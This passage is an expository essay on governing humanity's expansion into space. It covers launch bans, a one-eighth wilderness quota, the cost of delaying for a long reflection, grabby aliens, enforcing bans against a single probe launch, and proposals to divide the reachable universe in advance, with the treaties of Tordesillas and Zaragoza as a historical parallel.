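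Intelsat's history suggests that a leader and its followers can work together before they agree on permanent terms. It's a weaker guide to what happens when a launch ban expires, because Intelsat's members already had a working network when they renegotiated, and all of them would have lost something if it had collapsed. The end of a launch ban would be more like the start of the 1889 Oklahoma land run, when settlers waited at the boundary until noon to rush in and claim land. Anyone who expects the talks to fail will spend the years before the ban expires building launchers.

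Whether the ban lapses or continues by default therefore matters more than the length of its term. If it lapses unless everyone renews it, as MacAskill's clauses normally would, a party that wants to launch only has to block the renewal. If it continues until everyone agrees to end it, as the Antarctic mining ban does today, a party that opposes all settlement can keep it in place forever. Governments could try a compromise, such as short automatic extensions that a large majority can end.

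### Stopping at one eighth

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan argue that people should develop no more than an eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. They think this is less restrictive than it sounds, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

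They chose an eighth because of how exponential growth works. If the total amount used keeps doubling, it goes from an eighth to a quarter, then to a half, then to everything. Three doublings are left when the limit is reached. At a growth rate of 3.5% a year, one doubling takes

ln 2 / ln 1.035 ≈ 20 years

so an economy that hit the limit would have about 60 years to stop growing, or at least to stop needing more material. Someone who waited until half was gone would have only 20.

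Elvis and Milligan expect the economy, growing at the same rate, to reach an eighth in about 400 years. That is about twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. Faster growth shortens both periods.

| Doubling time | Twenty doublings, to reach an eighth | Three more doublings, to use everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (3.5% a year) | 400 years | 60 years |
| 7.3 years (10% a year) | 145 years | 22 years |
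| 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 20 months | 3 months |

People can notice a problem, argue about it and change course in 60 years, but not in three months. If AI makes industry grow as fast as some forecasters expect, a quota that relies on a warning period would therefore have to be set at a much smaller fraction. To get 60 years of warning from an industry that doubled every year, people would have to stop after using 1/2⁶⁰ of the asteroid belt, or about 2 tonnes.

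The limit would apply sector by sector, so a company could not use up every convenient asteroid and count the interior of Jupiter as the protected share. Elvis and Milligan have doubts about leaving the job to a central authority, and they intend the fraction to be flexible. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* gives the example of settlers on Mars who eventually need more than an eighth of the planet. People might let them have it and protect a larger share of the asteroid belt in exchange. Milligan calls the proposal "an invitation to dialogue".

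A quota on the use of the Solar System's resources would not protect the rest of the universe. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm of solar collectors that delivered a third of the Sun's output could supply enough energy in six hours to launch fusion probes to every reachable galaxy. With an eighth of the Sun's output, it would take sixteen hours.

A sphere with half the radius of the reachable universe contains the same fraction of its volume, an eighth, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Its edge is the farthest a craft could go and still return, and Ord shows that it is also the largest region in which every place can still affect every other. Settlers who stayed inside it could hear what humanity decided and act on it. But an order to stop might take billions of years to reach settlers who preferred to keep going, so people at home would have to build the limit into the probes.

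### What waiting costs

Estimates of how long the long reflection should last run from a few centuries to a million years. At first sight, even a short delay seems a great loss. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) considers only the local supercluster of galaxies, which has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people living for a century, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

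Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of what they offer, while a catastrophe loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Later estimates of the loss from delay are small. Ord's figure, about one part in 5 billion a year, covers only the galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of reach. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in an online discussion that a year of delay would lose about a billionth of the total value, five times as much.

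| Delay | Share lost, using Ord's rate | Galaxies lost | Share lost, using Christiano's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | about 4,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | about 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | about 4 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Losing four million galaxies would be terrible in absolute terms. But if the expected value of the future is half of what it could be, then on Christiano's figure a million years of reflection would only need to raise that share from 50% to a little over 50.05% to make up for the loss. It would be surprising if so much reflection didn't raise it further.

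Existential risk during the wait matters far more than the expansion of the universe. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so a risk of only one in 50 million per century would do as much expected damage as the expansion. Ord estimates the risk for the coming century at one in six, and risks on that scale are the best argument for not keeping everyone in one place. Ord thinks a civilisation with many independent settlements would survive disasters much better, though some of the dangers Stone describes would spread to all of them.

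Christiano expected people to wait far less than a million years. He had imagined a decade of deliberation, or perhaps a generation, but then said that even this might not be realistic. His best guess was that governments would first agree to protect people who move slowly from a huge competitive loss, and that people would then make up their minds at different times over some years or decades. He thought this guess was unlikely to be right in detail. The agreements between governments would need to give everyone a share in advance.

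### Civilisations that would not honour the reserve

Any ban would bind only humans. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled a universe in which a few civilisations appear at random and spread in all directions at close to the speed of light until their territories meet. Olson assumes that these civilisations have reached the limits of technology, so none can take territory that another has settled.

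An observer might get little warning of such a civilisation. Its leading probes are too thinly spread to see from far away, and only the engineering that follows them is visible. If we ignore cosmic expansion, probes that leave a galaxy a billion light years away at 99% of light speed arrive about ten million years after the light from their launch. If their builders wait longer than that before doing anything visible, the probes get here before we can see any sign of them.

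Hanson calls such civilisations grabby aliens. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, he says they expand fast and change what they reach, unlike quiet aliens, who might be common but are hard to see. In 2021 he and three colleagues argued that grabby aliens would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, since later civilisations would find the good places taken. They estimated that humanity's descendants could meet some in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Others doubt there is anyone to meet, and 80,000 Hours thinks intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare.

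Even if Hanson's group is right, a pause would lose humanity little territory. Suppose humans and aliens spread at the same speed and would meet after *T* years if humans left now. If humans leave *t* years late, the aliens take the extra ground first and the two sides split what remains. The border moves towards Earth by a fraction t/(2T) of its distance, whatever the speed, and humanity's volume shrinks by about three times that fraction. With aliens on every side, a delay of a million years reduces that volume by 0.75% if the meeting is 200 million years away and by 0.075% if it is 2 billion years away. These losses are larger than those from the expansion of the universe over the same delay. A delay of a thousand years loses less than one part in 100,000.

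### Whether resources gain value with age

Sandberg thinks settlers who used resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. If so, waiting would be an enormous gain. The figure comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. Empty space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cool it to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Distances will eventually double every 12 billion years, according to Ord, so it would take a little over a trillion years to get there.

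In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced aliens might already exist, asleep until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer.

Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a computer doesn't have to send its waste into empty space. The universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state. A civilisation can move one bit of disorder out of its computer by using up one bit of order in that matter, and this ratio will be the same in a trillion years. The 10³⁰ figure holds only if cold space is the only place to put the waste. They also built an explicit model of the process, which the original argument lacked, so the reply looks stronger than the hypothesis.

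Neither side of the debate over aestivation gives a reason to use resources quickly. But someone who believed in aestivation would still want to claim galaxies early and leave them unused, so a reserve has to restrict claims as well as use.

### Hanson's objection to a long pause

Waiting seems to sacrifice little only if people can wait without damaging themselves. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson argues that they can't. Irreversible change is normal, because millions of small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would take too many resources to undo. Preventing such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics.

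He also fears that the pause for reflection would never end, and so would itself fix humanity's values. People who grew up in a static world of moral discussion might come to see it as ideal, and if ending the pause required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going.

This is a strong objection to postponing every irreversible step, but a much weaker one to a launch ban. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A launch ban requires power over launchers and large industry in space, but it can leave languages, religions, families and most businesses alone. It also protects less, because it can only keep the stars available. By the time the ban ends, decades of unplanned change will have shaped the values of whoever decides what to do with them.

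The ban would still need an enforcer, and one strong enough to stop every launch might also be strong enough to claim the stars for itself. MacAskill sees a similar danger in plans for a single project to build superintelligent AI, and prefers versions that spread power among several parties.

### Catching a single launch

Olson points out that aggressive expansion requires only one probe, as long as the probe can copy itself and carries detailed enough instructions. A ban that stops 99 of 100 launches may therefore fail completely.

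How easily someone could hide a probe launch depends on the probe's speed and how much power they control. Accelerating a 1 kg probe to 99% of light speed takes at least as much energy as humanity uses in seven and a half hours, which would be hard to hide today. Reaching a tenth of light speed takes only about five days' output from a large power station. For someone who owned even a thousandth of a Dyson swarm, the faster launch would take less than two microseconds of that share's output, too little for anyone to notice.

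Under the overtaking rule, a probe launched a century later at 99% of light speed would pass one travelling at 10% after about 11 light years. A secret slow launch could therefore reach only about a dozen star systems first, if others respond in time. But the slow probe would reach the nearest star after 42 years, could finish a swarm there 31 years later at Armstrong and Sandberg's rate, and could then send out fast probes of its own. Most of the construction would happen in the last four years, and light from the star takes 4.2 years to reach Earth, so astronomers might first see the swarm at about the time it was finished.

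Inspectors would therefore have to catch the probe before it left or soon afterwards. They would need to:

- track every large power source in space, and every laser or accelerator that could push a probe;
- examine the payload of anything on course to leave the Solar System;
- know where all self-replicating machines are, including those that claim to be mining equipment;
- watch the nearest stars for signs of industry.

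No authority exists to monitor and enforce such a reserve. 80,000 Hours notes that even in Earth orbit, no international authority both monitors and enforces traffic rules. The parties would also have to keep some fast probes ready to chase anyone who broke the agreement, and agree on who controlled those probes.

The less a party gives up by cheating, the better inspectors have to be at catching it. Suppose *N* parties each expect an equal share of the universe after the ban, a successful cheat gets everything and a failed one gets nothing. Obeying is better only if the chance of getting caught is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 50% for two parties, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. This calculation holds only if a party values its billionth galaxy as much as its first, and few governments would. MacAskill makes this point about superintelligence. He thinks a country should much prefer 80% of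 a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it.

MacAskill is also fairly hopeful about cooperation over fast industrial growth, because rivals can watch each other's power stations and respond year by year. They could do the same while a Dyson swarm is being built, but a rival that cheats by launching successfully may never have to face the others again. A ban on launches is therefore much more likely to hold if it also limits the build-up beforehand.

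A longer ban also gives inspectors more chances to miss a launch. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing one each year, the chance of missing at least one is 0.3% over 30 years, about 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000 years.

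## Proposals to divide the reachable universe in advance

A launch ban is easier to keep if everyone knows what they will get when it ends. Otherwise, each party has to trust the others to share even after one of them can take everything. Some researchers therefore suggest that rivals agree on shares now, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Each party could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with its share, and the parties would never have to agree on what a good future is.

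### A sure share or a chance of everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in 2025 that the United States and China should both want a deal to divide power and resources in advance. They thought a country would value a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that exist after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Both countries could commit to the deal before either knew who would win, but afterwards the winner would have no reason to share.

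Whether a party should prefer the sure share depends on how much it values extra resources. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of its share, so that owning everything counts as 1 and each extra galaxy adds less than the one before. A sure 20% gives it a satisfaction of √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything gives it an average of only 0.20. It would accept a sure 4%, since √0.04 is also 0.20. A rival with the same tastes and an 80% chance of winning would accept 64%. Their minimum demands add up to 68% of the universe, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

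A party that values resources linearly, so that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much, gets 0.20 either way, so it is indifferent. Two such parties would demand at least 20% and 80%, leaving no surplus to divide. They would still have a reason to make a deal if a race would burn some of the commons, as in Hanson's model. If it would burn a tenth, they would accept as little as 18% and 72%, and could split the tenth they saved.

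Moorhouse developed the argument in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In his example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources. The winner of a race would have 10,000 units and the loser would have 1. He assumes that both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each would accept as few as 100 units to avoid the race, but an even split would give each 5,000. The table shows what happens when one country is ahead.

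| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Left over after both minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%. Moorhouse also shows that the amount left over tends to shrink with time. News can move the odds either way, but a move towards certainty reduces that amount more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. The leader may still hold out for better terms, in which case the weaker side would have to offer it something extra to sign early.

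These results depend on how the countries value resources. A leader with linear values and a 90% chance of winning would demand 90% of the resources rather than 40%. Moorhouse also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If two parties with square-root values each thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand 64%, and no division could satisfy both. Governments that overrate their own chances could easily reach this impasse.

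### Bets on wealth and on morality

Moorhouse also considers deals between people who don't know how much there will be to share. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if private buyers can get stars or sunlight, and 10 units if they can't, with even odds. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. If Bob promises her 30 units in the rich case and she promises him 8 in the poor one, her average holding rises from 55 units to 66. If Bob values units logarithmically, the deal raises what his uncertain share is worth to him from a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5.

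People could also bet on which moral view is correct. For example, Ava gives totalism a 10% chance of being correct, and thinks her resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben gives it the same chance but values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units whatever the answer. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Her expected impact nearly doubles, and Ben gains slightly. They would need someone to settle the question, and Moorhouse suggests an AI model they both agree on in advance. In a large market, Ava could gain up to about tenfold. She couldn't gain more, however high the moral stakes, because she would already be betting everything she owned on an outcome with a one in ten chance.

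### Which moral views can trade

Totalism is linear in resources, because twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. Common-sense ideas of a good future usually aren't, since a flourishing Milky Way would satisfy most people. But selfish desires can be linear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, mentions people who might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or who might collect galaxies for their own sake.

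MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection will bring everyone to the same view, even with superintelligent advisers. People who start from slightly different values and reflect in different ways may reach very different views. If so, humanity may have to divide the universe even after a long reflection.

Their most hopeful example is a trade in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and totalists get all the other galaxies. If each group starts with half of every galaxy, the totalists give up half of one galaxy and gain half of the other 20 billion, almost exactly doubling their holdings. The other group gives up only its share of galaxies it hardly cares about.

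Groups can also trade if they differ in patience or in their attitude to risk, or if the same resources can satisfy both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might build one society that is both blissful and wise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in it. The two groups might agree to keep the forests and prevent the worst of the animals' pain.

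Supporters of two different linear views have much less to offer each other. Each group wants as many galaxies as possible and wants to use all of them in its own exact way. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two people who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship. Either could trade more easily with an environmentalist than with the other believer. Supporters of a linear view may therefore get little more than the share they bring to the negotiation, so they have the strongest reason to race for a larger share beforehand.

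MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess how much competition altruists would face. If one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists would be about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences. Competition could increase later, because people who are already very rich may have only linear wants left. This is another argument for bargaining early, while many people would still be content with a small part of the universe.

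Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over some resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, on many moral views, even a small risk that such threats are carried out could destroy most of the future's value. For example, if misery counts 100 times as heavily as the happiness that the same resources could produce, using 1% of the universe to carry out threats would cancel out the other 99%. They want people to try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but aren't sure that any legal system could reliably do so.

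### Ways to cut up the universe

The simplest method is to divide the sky by direction. Ten parties could each get a cone with its tip at Earth. Each cone would contain about 2 billion galaxies, since galaxies are spread almost evenly on the largest scales. Inspectors could easily check which way a probe was heading. The borders would be precise, because an error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) amounts to only about 80,000 light years at the edge of the reachable universe, less than the width of the Milky Way. But the cones would divide nearby resources unfairly. One party would get Andromeda, another the crowded centre of the Milky Way, and a third mostly the nearly empty space outside the galaxy's disc. This could matter a lot, because a party needs nearby resources first.

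The parties could instead take turns choosing galaxies from a list, which would let them pick what they value most, or they could hold a separate lottery for each galaxy. With ten parties and 20 billion galaxies, luck would typically change a party's total by only about 40,000 galaxies, or 0.002%. Separate lotteries would also spread risks evenly, such as aliens already holding one region, but each party would have neighboring rivals everywhere. A single lottery for the whole universe would avoid the waste of a race, but risk-averse parties would still face the gamble they wanted to escape.

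The parties also have to agree on the size of each share. An equal division among everyone alive would give each person about 2.4 galaxies. An equal division among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each state about 100 million galaxies, which is more than 8,000 for every person in Nauru and one for every 14 people in India. *If the stars were given out today* considers a division in proportion to present wealth, under which someone with a thousandth of the world's wealth would get 20 million galaxies.

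*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a discussion, proposes dividing the Sun's output in the same way. Each person's share would be about 2,300 times the power all of humanity uses now. Nobody could use that much until someone had built collectors and habitats, so one participant suggested letting people assign their shares directly to large projects.

If people can sell their shares, an equal division may not stay equal. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Moorhouse recalls that most people soon sold theirs for trivial sums, which left a few insiders extremely rich. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, has an epilogue about dividing space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue lets people sell their claims, so those who were rich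 before advanced AI could end up owning other people's galaxies forever. The essay proposes banning such sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs. A ban would also prevent the trade between totalists and people who only want the Milky Way, unless groups could still swap one place for another.

The essay also suggests handing out only the space within 1,000 light years now, and assigning each later shell of 1,000 light years through some future competition or civic process. The space handed out now would contain roughly ten million stars, a tiny fraction of the Milky Way. But it would take 16.5 million rounds to reach the edge of the reachable universe, so the later shells would have to be much thicker. *AI 2040* similarly suggests releasing resources a tenth at a time, the first tenth immediately, the second after a hundred years, the third after a thousand, and the rest at ever longer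 intervals. If each date were ten times as far away as the one before, the last tenth would be handed out after ten billion years. By then, most of the galaxies would be out of reach of new probes from Earth.

### Who gets a share

Equal shares also require a list of who counts. If the list closes when the parties sign, everyone born later depends on what others leave them. If it stays open, a party can increase its share by creating more people. A digital mind that doubled its copies every day would have 8.6 billion after 33 days, more than the present human population, and could claim half of everything. A reader raised this problem in response to *Contra AI 2040*, and its author suggested treating all the copies as one person.

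Some of those affected by a division of the universe can't speak for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't go on strike, people who don't exist can't object, and companies could design digital minds never to complain. Trustees could hold shares for them, though somebody would have to choose the trustees. The parties could also agree to limit what anyone may do to the minds in their territory, which would protect those minds without giving them shares.

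Being able to make a deal is different from having interests that matter. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks an AI only has to act as if it can make deals and doesn't need to have experiences. An AI with no welfare could therefore negotiate for a galaxy, while an animal that can suffer could not.

People also disagree about who should own the future. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. People who hold these views might compromise by dividing the galaxies between them.

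Aliens can't take part in the negotiation, but the parties could at least promise to leave inhabited galaxies alone and to compensate anyone whose share shrinks as a result.

### The lines drawn at Tordesillas and Zaragoza

Spain and Portugal once divided lands that neither had seen. After Columbus returned in March 1493, King João II of Portugal claimed Columbus's discoveries under an earlier treaty. Pope Alexander VI, who came from Valencia, supported Spain and drew a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. The two crowns then negotiated directly, and at Tordesillas on 7 June 1494 they moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would get any new lands east of the line and Spain any to the west, and each had to hand over whatever its ships found on the other's side. Six years later, a Portuguese fleet landed in Brazil, on Portugal's side of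 the line. Some historians suspect that the Portuguese already knew of land there.

The Treaty of Tordesillas did not define a league or specify which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from. The two crowns planned a joint voyage to fix the line, but it never sailed. Sailors also had no reliable way to find their longitude. The treaty left the far side of the world undivided, which became a problem in 1521, when Magellan's expedition crossed the Pacific to the Moluccas, the islands that grew Europe's cloves. Experts from both countries met in 1524 but could not agree whose half the Moluccas were in.

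In the Treaty of Zaragoza of April 1529, Charles V of Spain sold Portugal his claim to the Moluccas for 350,000 ducats, and the two crowns drew a second line 297.5 leagues east of the islands. Charles kept the right to cancel the sale by repaying the money, which he never did. Modern measurements show that the islands were already in Portugal's half when it bought the claim.

Spain and Portugal fought over the Moluccas in the 1520s but otherwise mostly avoided fighting each other over their discoveries in the sixteenth century. Both still crossed the lines they had agreed on. Spain settled the Philippines from 1565, although the islands were on Portugal's side, and Portuguese settlers pushed far into Spain's part of South America. In 1750 the two crowns gave up the lines and agreed that each would mostly keep what it already occupied.

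Other countries had never accepted the lines. Henry VII of England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497, and French ships were soon trading in Brazil. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. In 1605 the Dutch took Ambon, in the Moluccas, from the Portuguese. None of these countries had signed the treaties or stood to gain from obeying them, and Spain and Portugal could not patrol two oceans. The people who already lived in these lands had no say either, and most were too weak to keep the Europeans out.

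An agreement between the United States and China to divide the universe would put every other country in the same position as France. The agreement might even be easier to ignore, because an excluded group would only need to launch one self-replicating probe. For the agreement to hold, the two powers would have to offer the others a share or be able to stop every launch.

### Keeping the agreement after the parties separate

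Spain and Portugal shared a border, so each could retaliate at home for what the other did overseas. Moorhouse's proposals for enforcing a deal mostly rely on rivals being similarly close. Rivals could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, with inspections like those in nuclear arms control. They could install AI systems that enforced the terms even against their own builders, or jointly build an impartial military to enforce them. He is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. A reader of the summary, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, replied that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

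A share of distant galaxies, like a reserved area of the seabed, is useful only to a party that can reach it, so an agreement would have to divide the Sun's output and the launchers first. If one party controlled both, the others would own galaxies they had no means of reaching.

Once the probes have left, enforcers would arrive far too late to stop a trespasser and might be unable to remove it. Each party would therefore be safest occupying its whole share early, with probes that wait for instructions. A party that preferred to finish reflecting before launching anything would have to trust its neighbours to leave its galaxies alone.

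### Whether a division would itself come too soon

A division leaves each party free to change its mind about its own share, but it fixes who gets a share. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends delaying decisions about who gets what in space, which is nearly the opposite of an early deal. Moorhouse partly shares this concern, and worries that people will sign away enormous resources before they are wise enough to do so, then later see that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time.

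He suggests several safeguards. People could be allowed to commit only 10% of their eventual claims, or be required to show that they understood the terms. A future AI model could cancel deals that it judged badly conceived. The parties could also divide only the resources they expect to use within 20 years and negotiate again later. But they might race for a stronger position before the deadline, as with a launch ban that expires, and whoever was ahead could demand better terms.

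This problem is hard to avoid completely. An early deal protects the weaker party only if the stronger party can't reopen the deal after learning that it has won, but that also prevents anyone from correcting the deal's mistakes. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors said that people should mostly hand such questions to AI systems, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve them, but acknowledged that making them that good could be very difficult.

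The parties could leave a large part of the universe unassigned so that later generations could use it to correct mistakes. If they divided all of it, a party that later decided digital minds had deserved a share could give them some of its own galaxies, but it couldn't make anyone else do the same.
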